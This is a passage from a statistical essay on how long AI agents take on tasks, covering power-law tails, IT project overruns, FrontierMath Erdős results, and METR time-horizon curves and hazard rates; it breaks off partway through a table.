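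All seven exponents are well below 1, so the mean number of attempts would be infinite for every model if the power law continued to arbitrarily small success rates. The exponent nearly doubles as the parameter count increases about 170-fold, so greater ability seems to make the tail lighter, as Kwa's model predicts. If every low success rate had been higher by the same factor in the larger models, the exponent would not have changed.

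Schaeffer and colleagues also analyzed attempts to jailbreak AI models into complying with 159 harmful requests. Under text attacks, six models followed a power law with exponents from 0.256 to 0.492, which would again make the mean infinite. A seventh model, Llama 3 8B, showed no power law because attackers succeeded against it on every request within the number of attempts allowed, leaving no group of extremely resistant requests to create a tail.

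The infinite means are tentative because they depend on extrapolating the behavior of p very close to zero. An experiment cannot measure a success rate below about one divided by the number of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues also analyze distributions such as the beta and the Kumaraswamy but not the lognormal, and a lognormal spread of difficulty could look similar over the measured range while giving a finite mean.

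They also suspect that the tails partly reflect how people build and choose benchmarks. Designers deliberately include problems of varying difficulty, and researchers pay more attention to results with an interesting pattern. The steps of an ordinary task are not selected in this way. Each attempt at a benchmark problem is also a complete, independent answer, whereas an agent stuck on a step can learn from what it has already tried.

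### Overruns in software projects

The largest body of evidence on human work concerns whole projects rather than single steps. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) collected data on 5,392 information technology projects that firms and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. They could calculate the ratio of actual to estimated cost for 4,677 of them. The median ratio was 1.0, so the typical project cost about what its planners expected, but the mean was 1.8. The most extreme case was a small workflow project budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

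The researchers fitted a power law to the projects that cost more than twice their estimate, of which there were 495 according to an *Author's clarification* (2023). The published exponent of 2.3 describes the density, so the tail exponent as defined here is one lower, or 1.3. The fitted distribution therefore has a finite mean and infinite variance. Under this fit, about 5% of these projects cost more than 20 times their estimate.

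Flyvbjerg and colleagues also compared the power law with a lognormal. Their goodness-of-fit tests did not reject the power law but did reject the lognormal, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.03. A direct comparison on all projects that went over budget also favored the power law.

The way the fitted exponent changes with the cutoff is also evidence against a lognormal. A lognormal eventually falls faster than any power law, so its fitted exponent rises as the cutoff moves further into the tail. In these data the exponent tends to fall instead. For cutoffs between about 7 and 19 times the estimate, it drops below 1, which would make the mean infinite. But if the main fit is right, only about 95 projects lie above the lower of these cutoffs and fewer than 30 above the higher one, so the evidence for an infinite mean is much weaker than the evidence for a heavy tail.

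Percival, in a blog post about research on different kinds of projects, gives a second-hand tail exponent of 0.92 for IT cost overruns. Taken literally, that implies an infinite mean, whereas an exponent of 1.3 implies a finite one. A fairly small disagreement about the exponent therefore leaves it uncertain whether the mean is finite, which is the question that matters most for Kwa's threshold.

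Time overruns look less extreme than cost overruns. For 962 projects with schedule data, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found a tail exponent of 2.3, which implies a finite mean and variance. For 158 projects with data on effort, the exponent was 1.6. Their tests could not reject a power law in either case, but this does not show that a power law fits better than a lognormal. Time overruns may be less extreme because managers can add people to a late project, which would increase its cost more than its delay.

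Flyvbjerg and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Little of 106 software projects at one company. On average, the projects took twice as long as estimated, and the worst took nearly seven times as long. Little concluded that the ratios of actual to estimated duration followed a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean. With so few projects, the far tail would contain only a handful of cases, so his conclusion is at most weak evidence against a power law.

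These overruns also limit how heavy-tailed single steps can be, because a project cannot finish before its slowest step does. If the ratio of actual to estimated project time has tail exponent 2.3, then the time of any one step, divided by the same estimate, cannot have a heavier tail. On this evidence, the tail exponent for steps in IT projects would be well above 1, the threshold for a finite mean.

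An important weakness of that conclusion is that the sample excludes canceled projects. A step that nobody can finish is a good reason to cancel a project, so the missing projects may include many of the longest delays. Bad results may also be underrepresented because 29 of the 367 firms that the researchers contacted agreed to provide data, and firms that track their performance carefully may run better projects.

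Dividing by an estimate also removes some of the variation. If planners know a step will be slow and allow a year for it, a year of work counts as no overrun. Kwa's model concerns how long the step takes, expected or not.

### Delays that spread

Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose a different mechanism for their power law, in which a problem in one part of a system creates problems in the parts that depend on it. They compare this to a forest fire, in which the damage from a lightning strike depends on how many clusters of trees are connected to the one it hits.

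To test the idea, they simulated projects with 300 components. About half had no other components depending on them, most of the rest had between one and five, one had 25, and one had 75. In each run, one random component went over its cost by up to 280 times, with every amount equally likely. The same overrun spread to every component that depended on it, directly or indirectly.

Across 5,000 simulated projects, the largest overruns were consistent with a power law with tail exponent 1.5. Each project in the fitted tail cost at least 28.7 times its original estimate, so overruns must have spread to at least 30 components. The initial overruns did not follow a power law, which suggests that dependence between components can produce an approximate power law.

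The simulation is better evidence for a tail that looks heavy than for one with no upper limit. No simulated project could take more than 281 times its estimate, so the fitted tail covers less than a factor of ten. The estimate of its exponent was also very imprecise, with a standard deviation of 2.0 when the researchers repeatedly resampled the simulated projects. Long delays in a tail like this can occur without any intrinsically hard step, because they come from having to redo work in many places. Kwa's model excludes this by assuming that subtask times are independent.

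### Open problems in mathematics

Some of the most direct data on how long AI agents take on very hard problems come from Epoch AI, a research organization that runs AI benchmarks. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 problems posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. Bloom chose the problems from 652 open ones for their interest and apparent difficulty. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

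Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra also disproved problem 1 in this run, but the attempt cost $405, so the result didn't count. Astra could exceed the $300 limit because OpenAI had not yet published its prices, and its attempts ran to about $550.

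Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 | 5, 6, 8, 12, 15 and 19 hours |
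| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 | 8, 9, 16 and 17 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

On problems 74 and 126, every attempt succeeded, and the slowest took less than four times as long as the fastest. Times varied more between problems. The fastest success took 5 hours on problem 74 and 41 hours on problem 571, and 63 problems remained unsolved. This pattern fits differences in problem difficulty better than a heavy tail caused by luck within each run, although ten runs on two problems could easily miss rare, very long delays.

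Part of the difficulty may be writing the formal proof rather than finding the idea. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture. An OpenAI model resolved it with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical language, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Most of that length came from deriving a deep result that the original proof could cite. One result missing from a library can therefore make the final step of a task far larger than everything before it.

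Five solved problems are far too few to determine a tail exponent. The standard error of a fitted exponent is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of observations, which is about 4.5% of the exponent for the 495 IT projects and 45% for five problems. A power law fitted to the cheapest success on each solved problem has an exponent of 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 1.1, so the mean could be finite or infinite.

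More seriously, the fit above leaves out the unsolved problems, as if Astra could never solve them. If we assume instead that Astra would eventually solve all 63, each at a cost of more than $550, the fitted exponent falls to about 0.03, which would put the median cost of a solution at hundreds of billions of dollars. This absurd figure suggests that a single power law is the wrong description, but the data can't show what should replace it.

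When an attempt stops at a budget limit, a very slow subtask looks the same as a dead end. Some of these problems might even be dead ends for any agent, since a conjecture can be independent of Lean's axioms, meaning it can be neither proved nor disproved from them. Two successes in 68 attempts could come from a lognormal with a large median, a power law with an infinite mean, or a mixture of easy problems and dead ends.

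Repeated attempts help to estimate a problem's success rate only if there are many of them. Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved problems, about three per problem, and all failed. Three failures in a row would happen one time in eight even if the chance of success on each attempt were 50%. To estimate b, researchers would need to know how many problems have success rates of 1%, 0.1% and lower, which would take hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem. Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic study of how the number of solutions grows with the budget and the number of attempts.

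By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. At least 12 of the 63 problems that Astra had failed to solve in Epoch AI's attempts were therefore solvable, but this does not show that Astra would have solved them with more time.

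## From time limits and failed steps to success curves

Kwa's model describes how long steps take, but benchmarks mostly record whether an agent succeeded. Comparing the two requires a deadline, so that a run that takes too long counts as a failure. Kwa's model has none, and the calculations here that add one are not his. If the agent is allowed an average of c minutes per step, a task of n steps has a total budget of cn minutes, and time saved on one step can be used on another.

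### Deadlines and dead ends

If the mean time per step is finite and c is above it, longer tasks are more likely to finish on time. When a = 2, the mean is 2 minutes. If c = 3, a task of n steps uses about 2n of its 3n minutes, which leaves n minutes to spare. The task is most likely to miss the deadline because a single step uses up all the spare time. Each of the n steps has a chance of n^(−2) of doing this, so the task fails with a probability of about 1/n, which is 1% for 100 steps and 0.1% for 1,000.

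The improvement is slower nearer the threshold. The agent with six approaches from the earlier example has a = 1.5 and needs 3 minutes per step on average. With a budget of 4 minutes per step, it would miss the deadline on about 10% of 100-step tasks and 1% of 10,000-step tasks.

If c is below the mean, success falls exponentially with n. When the mean is infinite, every c is below it, so no budget of this kind is enough. To see why, let T be the time for a step and λ any positive number. Because the steps are independent,

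P(total time ≤ cn) ≤ [e^(λc) × E(e^(−λT))]^n,

where E denotes the average. The inequality holds because e^(λ(cn − total)) is at least 1 whenever the task finishes on time and is positive otherwise, so its average is at least the chance of finishing. With an infinite mean, E(e^(−λT)) drops so steeply as λ rises from zero that some λ makes the bracket smaller than 1. Its nth power then shrinks exponentially.

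For a = 0.5, the average is close to 1 − √(πλ) when λ is small. The bracket is smallest near λ = π/(4c²), where it is about e^(−π/(4c)). When c is well above 1 and the task is long, the chance of success therefore falls at a rate of about π/(4c) per step. With 100 minutes per step, the agent finishes about 69% of 10-step tasks on time, 21% of 100-step tasks and 1.2% of 400-step tasks. On long tasks, its chance of success roughly halves with every 88 additional steps. Doubling the budget per step doubles this half-life.

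The exponential fall can be too slow to matter. With a budget of 10 minutes per step, the half-life is about 27,000 steps at a = 1, which is exactly on the threshold, and about 8 steps at a = 0.5.

Dead ends produce the same pattern without any deadline. If each step has a chance q of being a dead end, the agent completes n steps with probability (1 − q)^n. One dead end in every 128 steps gives a half-life of 88 steps, and so does one fatal, unnoticed mistake in every 128. A half-life measured from successes and failures can't show whether the agent was slow, permanently stuck or wrong. Rerunning the tasks with twice the budget would distinguish slowness from the other two, because the half-life would double if the agent was merely slow and otherwise stay the same.

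All of this assumes that the agent can move time between steps. If it must finish every step within c minutes, its chance of success is (1 − c^(−a))^n, which falls exponentially with n for any a. With a = 2 and a limit of 3 minutes, one step in nine runs over, and the half-life is 6 steps. If the agent could pool the same 3 minutes per step across the whole task, it would almost certainly finish a long task.

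### A constant hazard

Ord's model starts from failed steps instead of slow ones. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, or half-life, its chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes is

p(success) = 2^(−t/h).

The simplest justification for the model is that a task consists of equally long steps, each with the same independent chance of failure, and that one failed step ruins the whole task. Ord points out that the steps need not be equal. The model only requires that an hour of work carry the same total risk however it is divided into steps.

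The model has a single free parameter, so every other horizon is a fixed fraction of h. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Beyond that, each additional nine of reliability makes the horizon ten times shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI system at the time, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, while the model predicts 0.32. Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

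The model also explains why METR found almost the same doubling time for the 50% horizon (212 days) and the 80% horizon (213 days). If new AI models halve the hazard every seven months, every horizon doubles every seven months. On that schedule, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

Ord compared exponential curves with METR's log-logistic curves by eye for six agents. The exponential fitted some agents better and others worse, and he preferred it because it is simpler. He called for a formal comparison and described the constant hazard as a baseline for finding departures.

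METR's data on people already showed one departure from a constant hazard. People succeeded on about half of the tasks at the 1.5-hour mark, so a constant hazard would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. People may be better than AI agents at repairing earlier mistakes, or the graph may combine people of different abilities, which would also flatten the curve.

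### A hazard that changes

The Weibull distribution adds a second parameter, the shape k:

p(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

When k is 1, this is Ord's model. When k is below 1, success is lower than under an exponential on tasks shorter than h and falls more slowly on longer ones.

Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data in early 2026. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives Hamilton's estimates of the shape parameter k as between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that he changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since adding a parameter never makes the fit worse. He concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on, though differences between tasks could produce the same curve without any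 such decline.

The estimates of k changed little as models improved. The improvement came from the other parameter, which lowers the hazard at all task lengths. A person and an agent with the same 50% horizon would thus perform differently on tasks of other lengths. With a one-hour horizon, k = 0.37 gives a 14% chance of success on a 16-hour task, and k = 0.6 gives about 3%. On a one-minute task, the chances are 86% and 94%, respectively.

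Claude Opus 4.5's results puzzled Ord. Its 50% horizon was very long for its time but its 80% horizon was ordinary, a pattern that a lower k, closer to the human value, would produce. However, its fitted k was similar to other agents', while its overall hazard was similar to humans'. Ord suspected that the data on any single model were too noisy to resolve the discrepancy.

### One agent under three curves

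Hamilton also compared the Weibull with METR's log-logistic curve. According to Ord, the two fit about equally well, though the log-logistic fits slightly better. The curves are close in the middle but differ at the ends, as an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour illustrates.

| | Exponential | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 12 seconds |
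| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Success on a 2-hour task | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| Success on a 4-hour task | 6% | 20% | 25% |
| Success on a 16-hour task | 0.002% | 3% | 10% |

Between 9 minutes and 4 hours, the Weibull and the log-logistic differ by a few percentage points at most, a gap that would be hard to detect in benchmark data. Their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about four, and their 99.9% horizons by a factor of about ten. These ratios depend on the parameters, so they would vary between agents.

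More data on the shortest and longest tasks would be hard to collect. On a 12-second task, the three curves give failure rates of about 0.2%, 2.2% and 1%, so telling them apart would take hundreds of independent tasks of that length. METR also has too few very long tasks, a shortage that affects the best models most.

Ord slightly favors the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and he calls horizons at 99% reliability "deeply uncertain". A company that needs an agent to succeed 99 times in 100 therefore cannot work out a safe task length from the 50% horizon. The curves give usable estimates of an agent's success rate mainly for tasks a few times longer or shorter than that horizon.

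A fixed time budget and one distribution of step times can't produce METR's curves on their own, because the measured curves fall too gently. Suppose every task had the same total budget and human time were proportional to the number of steps. With a = 0.5 and a budget that gives a 50% chance of finishing 100 steps, the chance would be 18% for 200 steps and 0.7% for 400. An agent well above the threshold would go from almost certain success to almost certain failure over an even narrower range. Both curves are steeper than the exponential, whereas the measured ones are shallower. Differences in difficulty between tasks could flatten the predicted curves, and so could larger budgets for longer tasks.

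### Why the 80% horizon moves

In METR's March note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry examined how much the 80% horizon depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The log-logistic curve implies near-certain success on very easy tasks, but models occasionally fail them. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and an agent succeeds only 90% of the time, the failures count heavily against the fit. The fitting procedure then makes the entire curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon. It also raises the 50% horizon of the strongest models, because there are too few very long tasks to constrain that end of the curve.

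Barry demonstrated the effect by altering the results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

A mistake in METR's own code had a similar effect. Until 3 March, the fitting procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

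Barry then tried other curves. One capped success at 99.5% so that an occasional failure on an easy task would not distort the fit. Others used the Weibull, a curve with much thicker tails, or local averages that assume no overall shape. For recent models, the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR's published 80% horizons may therefore be too low, though the 50% horizons stayed within their wide confidence intervals.

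To see which curve predicts best, Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time, refitted each curve and predicted the results on that family. The version that gave every model the same slope β predicted best. The Weibull, the local averages and most versions of METR's own curve came next, with about equal accuracy.

Under the log-logistic curve, the 80% horizon is 4^(−1/β) times the 50% horizon. If the slope β is the same for every model, this ratio is too, and the 80% horizon adds no information about a model beyond its 50% horizon. The apparent differences in reliability between models with similar 50% horizons, including the one that puzzled Ord, may then be mostly noise.

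#### Errors in the human times

Mislabeled task lengths also flatten the curve. If someone labels a 3-hour task as a 1-hour task, agents that fail it will appear to fail at one-hour work. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Labels for the longest tasks depend most on guesses. According to METR's description of the current suite, only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times.

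Barry added artificial errors to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons with no errors. For Claude Opus 4.6, the corrected 50% horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes under METR's standard curve, 7 hours 51 minutes with a shared slope, and 6 hours 49 minutes under the Weibull. The corrected 80% horizons ranged from 1 hour 14 minutes to 1 hour 30 minutes. The correction brought the curves closer together, so some of their disagreement probably came from errors in the task lengths affecting each curve differently. METR warns against relying on the exact figures, because adding a realistic amount of error sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

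The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the choice of curve. When Barry excluded tasks with public solutions, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of research-engineering problems that the model did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. He considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, and the confidence intervals already include it.

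#### Typical tasks and random tasks

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Moss fitted an item-response model, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Moss's version allows tasks that take people the same time to differ in difficulty.

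An 80% horizon can then mean either the task length at which the agent has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of tasks chosen at random. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance on a third of 15-minute tasks, which are of average difficulty, a 99% chance on a third that are much easier, and a 17% chance on a third that are much harder. It will succeed on only about 65% of them overall, because an easy task can raise its chance by at most 20 points, while a hard one can lower it by far more. The two definitions agree at 50% if difficulty is spread evenly around the average, because the gains on easier tasks then cancel the losses on harder ones.

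Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one. METR's figure was 15 minutes. Because this was closer to his estimate for a typical task, he concluded that METR was overstating what the model could do on a random task.

METR researchers disagreed in the comments, arguing that they fit their curve to all the tasks near each length, easy and hard, so it already comes closer to describing a random task. Moss accepted that METR does not compute the typical horizon, but doubted that its method captures the random one, which requires averaging over the spread in difficulty. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, his model gave a horizon of 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one, while METR's estimate was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons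 about twice as long as METR's. He suggested that Moss's were short because Moss had included tasks with guessed human times, so errors in the guesses looked like differences in difficulty.

Barry's local averages offer a partial check, because they describe random tasks directly and require no assumptions about how difficulty varies. For Claude Opus 4.6, they imply an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes before any correction for errors, close to the 70 minutes from METR's standard curve. A tenfold error therefore seems unlikely for that model. The definition still matters to anyone planning to use an agent, because they will usually have a random task rather than a typical one.

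Moss also finds that a steady exponential and an accelerating trend fit past horizons about equally well. The 50% horizon would pass 125 years between 2031 and 2033 under the exponential trend, but could do so as early as 2028 under the accelerating one.

#### Difficulty that does not rise steadily with time

METR's curve does not allow for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. Fithian and Drew Nguyen compared METR's original curve and the shared-slope version with two models that allow for it. They used twelve measures of how well each model predicts results on held-out task families, including measures aimed at the 50% and 80% horizons. The shared-slope curve beat METR's original on eleven, and both of the new models beat the shared-slope curve on all twelve.

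Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those from the GPT-4 period. For some of these models, the 50% horizon moved outside METR's confidence interval. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same over the task lengths in the suite.

Any horizon within the flat stretch is hard to estimate precisely. If 5-minute and 25-minute tasks are about equally hard, a small change in an agent's success rate can move its horizon from one length to the other. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes, which is in this range. That may be another reason that estimates of this horizon vary so much.

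*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task difficulty from AI results on several benchmarks and finds that it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, without a bend. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a straight line can fit the whole range well and part of it poorly. In METR's data, the straight-line horizons track Fithian and Nguyen's separate estimates of model ability almost perfectly, so they rank models well even where the number of minutes is wrong.

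### Why longer tasks fail more often

Ord's model treats failure as a chance event that can happen on any step. The same exponential curve can arise even if chance plays no part during a run. Suppose each task draws its steps at random from a large pool, and the agent can never do 2% of the steps in the pool. It will complete 98% of one-step tasks, 36% of 50-step tasks and 13% of 100-step tasks, with a half-life of 34 steps. In this account, the hazard is the share of steps in the pool that the agent can't do. If training halves that share, the half-life doubles, so a steady exponential rise in horizons means that the share of impossible steps has been shrinking exponentially.

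The two accounts differ in what happens when the agent tries the same task again. If failure is luck, the agent may well succeed at a task it failed before. If failure comes from impossible steps, the agent will fail every attempt at a task that contains one and succeed at every attempt at a task that doesn't. In METR's data, Fithian and Nguyen found that all of an AI model's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time. A statistical model with independent runs and METR's usual assumptions would predict about 60%.

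The excess of unanimous results suggests that the pool is at least part of the explanation. The remaining 17% show that its steps are not all either possible or impossible. Many probably lie near the limit of what an agent can do, where longer thinking or another attempt could change the result.

A pool can also explain why success falls more slowly than an exponential, because long tasks often repeat the same kinds of work. If a 100-step task has only 40 distinct kinds of step, an agent that can do 98% of the pool will complete 45% of such tasks, compared with 13% if all 100 steps were different. Other difficulties may not grow with length. An agent that misunderstands the instructions of one task in ten will fail a tenth of tasks for that reason, whatever their length, and the effect on the curve is most noticeable for short tasks.

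Neither account explains why some steps would be hard for an agent, or why long tasks would contain more of them. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an informal post by a co-author of METR's time-horizon paper, considers what could go wrong when a model attempts a long task. It starts from the premise that developers probably train models on many more short tasks than long ones, because short tasks are easier to make and cost less to run.

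The author considers random failure on each step "definitely part" of the explanation, but not all of it. Human time is not proportional to the number of steps an agent takes, and a constant failure rate cannot explain why the same model has different horizons in different fields.

Long tasks may also differ in kind from short ones. A one-minute programming task usually has a clear goal and answer, while an eight-hour task is more likely to require judgment about design. Models seem to have less of this judgment than people who write code equally well. METR scores its long tasks automatically, so they involve less judgment than much real work, but they still require the model to build complex software or improve an experiment over several rounds.

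Many of METR's longest tasks come from specialized areas such as cryptography and machine learning, so a higher proportion of the steps they draw from the pool may be ones the agent has never learned to do. The author doubts that this explains the results on METR's tasks, since models know a lot about those subjects, but thinks it could matter more for work in general. If harder steps are more common in long tasks, a steep fall in success is weak evidence about whether an agent could do a long series of easy steps.

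Some of the difficulty may come from the length of the run itself. After many hours, a model is working from a long record of its own output, which is unlike most of its training data, and earlier mistakes in that record may lead it to make more. The hazard would then rise during a task, which fits poorly with Ord's reading of the Weibull curves, although differences between tasks could hide the rise.

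The author considers poor management of time and resources a neglected explanation. A model can write a short function without planning, but to get the best result from eight hours of experiments, it has to decide how to divide its time and computing power. Models are bad at judging how long their own work takes. They also often persist with a failing approach instead of trying another, which in Kwa's model wastes the other approaches they know.

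## Whether the risk of failure rises or falls within a task

Suppose an agent has worked for four hours on an eight-hour task without going wrong. The second four hours are safer than the first if its hazard falls as the task goes on, and riskier if its hazard rises. A rising hazard also means that each extension of a run reduces reliability more than the one before. Ord concluded from the Weibull fits that the hazard falls, but METR's success curve compares different tasks rather than following agents through each one. Differences in difficulty between tasks can make the hazard appear to fall even when it doesn't fall within any task.

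### Why a curve across tasks can mislead

Suppose an agent's hazard is constant within each task. At every task length, half of the tasks are hard for it, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 99% | 75% |
| 100 minutes | 0.1% | 93% | 47% |
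| 1,000 minutes | 0% | 50% | 25% |

The hazard is constant on each task, but it appears to fall steeply if the last column is read as the progress of a typical run, from about 3.5% a minute at the start to less than 0.1% a minute after 100 minutes. A Weibull curve through the 10-minute and 1,000-minute values has k = 0.34, lower than Hamilton's estimates for the leading models. The hazard appears to fall because most failures on short tasks come from the hard half. By 100 minutes the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks, so extra length adds failures only on the easy ones, where its hazard is low.

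Ord raised this problem himself in a footnote to his 2025 paper. He wrote that some tasks are plausibly easier than others per minute of human time, and that averaging their exponential curves gives a curve with a thicker tail. Each task could therefore have a constant hazard even if the average curve doesn't show one.

If each task has a constant hazard, averaging over tasks of different difficulty can make the success curve fall more slowly than an exponential, but never faster. A shallow curve is therefore weak evidence that the hazard falls within a task. A curve steeper than an exponential would be better evidence that the hazard rises, provided that long and short tasks contain the same mix of difficulty.

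*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that success falls faster with task length than a constant failure rate per step predicts, based on 23,392 runs by ten models. Between short and medium-length tasks, success dropped by 16.5 percentage points on average, which is already more than a constant rate predicts for most of the models. The paper attributes this to agents persisting in their mistakes instead of recovering. But some of its evidence fits at least as well with another explanation, that the very long tasks may have been harder from the outset. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing even the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. For DeepSeek V3 the figures were 2% and 11%. Mistakes carried over from earlier subtasks cannot explain these runs, because the agent never completed the first one.

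### Which hazards fit a given curve

Zhao worked out which within-task hazards could produce a given curve. In this model, an agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes is

p(success) = e^(−D × (t/s)^k).

Here, s sets the time scale and k is the Weibull shape within a task. D is the task's difficulty factor, which differs between tasks of the same length. The example above is a special case with k = 1 and two values of D, one a hundred times the other.

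Zhao proved that a log-logistic curve with slope β can come from any within-task shape k that is at least β, if D varies in the right way. With β = 0.8, the hazard could be falling slightly (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising in proportion to time (k = 2). The average curve would be identical in all three cases, so more tasks or more precise human times would not help distinguish them.

Mixing tasks of different difficulty only flattens the average curve, so the curve for a single task must be at least as steep, and the slope sets a minimum for k. Mixing also lowers the shape in Weibull fits, so Hamilton's estimates are only minimums for k within a task, and all of them are compatible with a constant or rising hazard. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and widely varying difficulty, a Weibull fit to the average gave a shape of 0.53.

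A slope (β) above 1 would rule out both a constant hazard and a falling one. This is easy to check from published horizons, because β is above 1 only if the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 50% horizons four to six times as long as the 80% horizons, which correspond to slopes between 1 and about 0.77. For most agents, the curve is therefore compatible with a constant, falling or rising hazard.

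### What repeated runs add

Running the same agent on the same task more than once can separate the possibilities. If the runs are independent, the chance that two runs both succeed on a task with difficulty D is the square of the chance for one:

e^(−2D × (t/s)^k) = e^(−D × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k).

The right-hand side is the chance that a single run succeeds on a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds for every D, so it also holds for the average over any mixture. If task length is plotted in doublings, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted by 1/k.

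If the hazard is constant, the factor is 2, because one two-hour run carries the same total risk as two one-hour runs. If the hazard rises, the second hour of a run is riskier than the first, so a single run shorter than two hours carries as much risk as two one-hour runs. The factor is then less than 2, and it is 1.4 when k = 2. If the hazard falls, the factor is more than 2, and it is 4 when k = 0.5.

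In the example with hard and easy tasks, two runs at a 100-minute task both succeed 44% of the time. A single run's success rate drops to 44% at 200 minutes, so the factor is 2, which is the correct result for a constant hazard. If all 100-minute tasks were equally hard, two runs would both succeed only 22% of the time (47% squared). The single-run curve reaches 22% at about 1,200 minutes, so the factor would be 12, and the hazard really would be falling steeply.

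How often repeated runs agree therefore provides the information that the success curve lacks. In Fithian and Nguyen's analysis of METR's runs, an AI model's runs on the same task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, against about 60% expected for independent runs. Their statistical model allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It also lets one AI model's runs on one task resemble each other more than these differences explain, because a single measure of ability and a single measure of difficulty don't fully describe how a particular AI will do on a particular task.

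Such strong agreement suggests a high k. If, for most tasks of a given length, an agent succeeds either almost always or almost never, differences between tasks have flattened the average curve considerably, and the curve for each task must be much steeper than the average.

Zhao cites another analysis of METR's runs that supports the same conclusion. Merlet Echavarría calculated the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. With a constant hazard, the ordinary 50% horizon should be four times this length. It was only 2.3 to 2.4 times as long on average, which gives a k of about 1.6 in Zhao's model. Merlet Echavarría interpreted the gap between the two lengths as a measure of reliability and drew no conclusion about hazards.

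### What METR's runs suggest

Zhao applied the two-run method to both public releases of METR's data. The older release has 170 tasks and 41,629 runs, and the newer one has 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. They share 155 tasks, so the newer release is not an independent replication. Zhao defined frontier models as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, which gave five in the older release and ten in the newer.

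Runs might agree for reasons unrelated to the task. If METR launched several runs together and a server was faulty, they might all fail, and the method would wrongly count this as evidence of a rising hazard. Zhao therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs of runs from different batches, where a gap of more than an hour between start times separated one batch from the next. Five frontier models in each release had enough such pairs.

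The table uses Zhao's estimates to show how many times longer a task must be for one success to be as unlikely as two successes in two attempts at the original. This factor is 2 if the hazard is constant, less than 2 if it rises and more than 2 if it falls. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.30 (1.15 to 1.70) | – |
| o3 | 1.31 (1.13 to 1.70) | 1.38 (1.16 to 1.84) |
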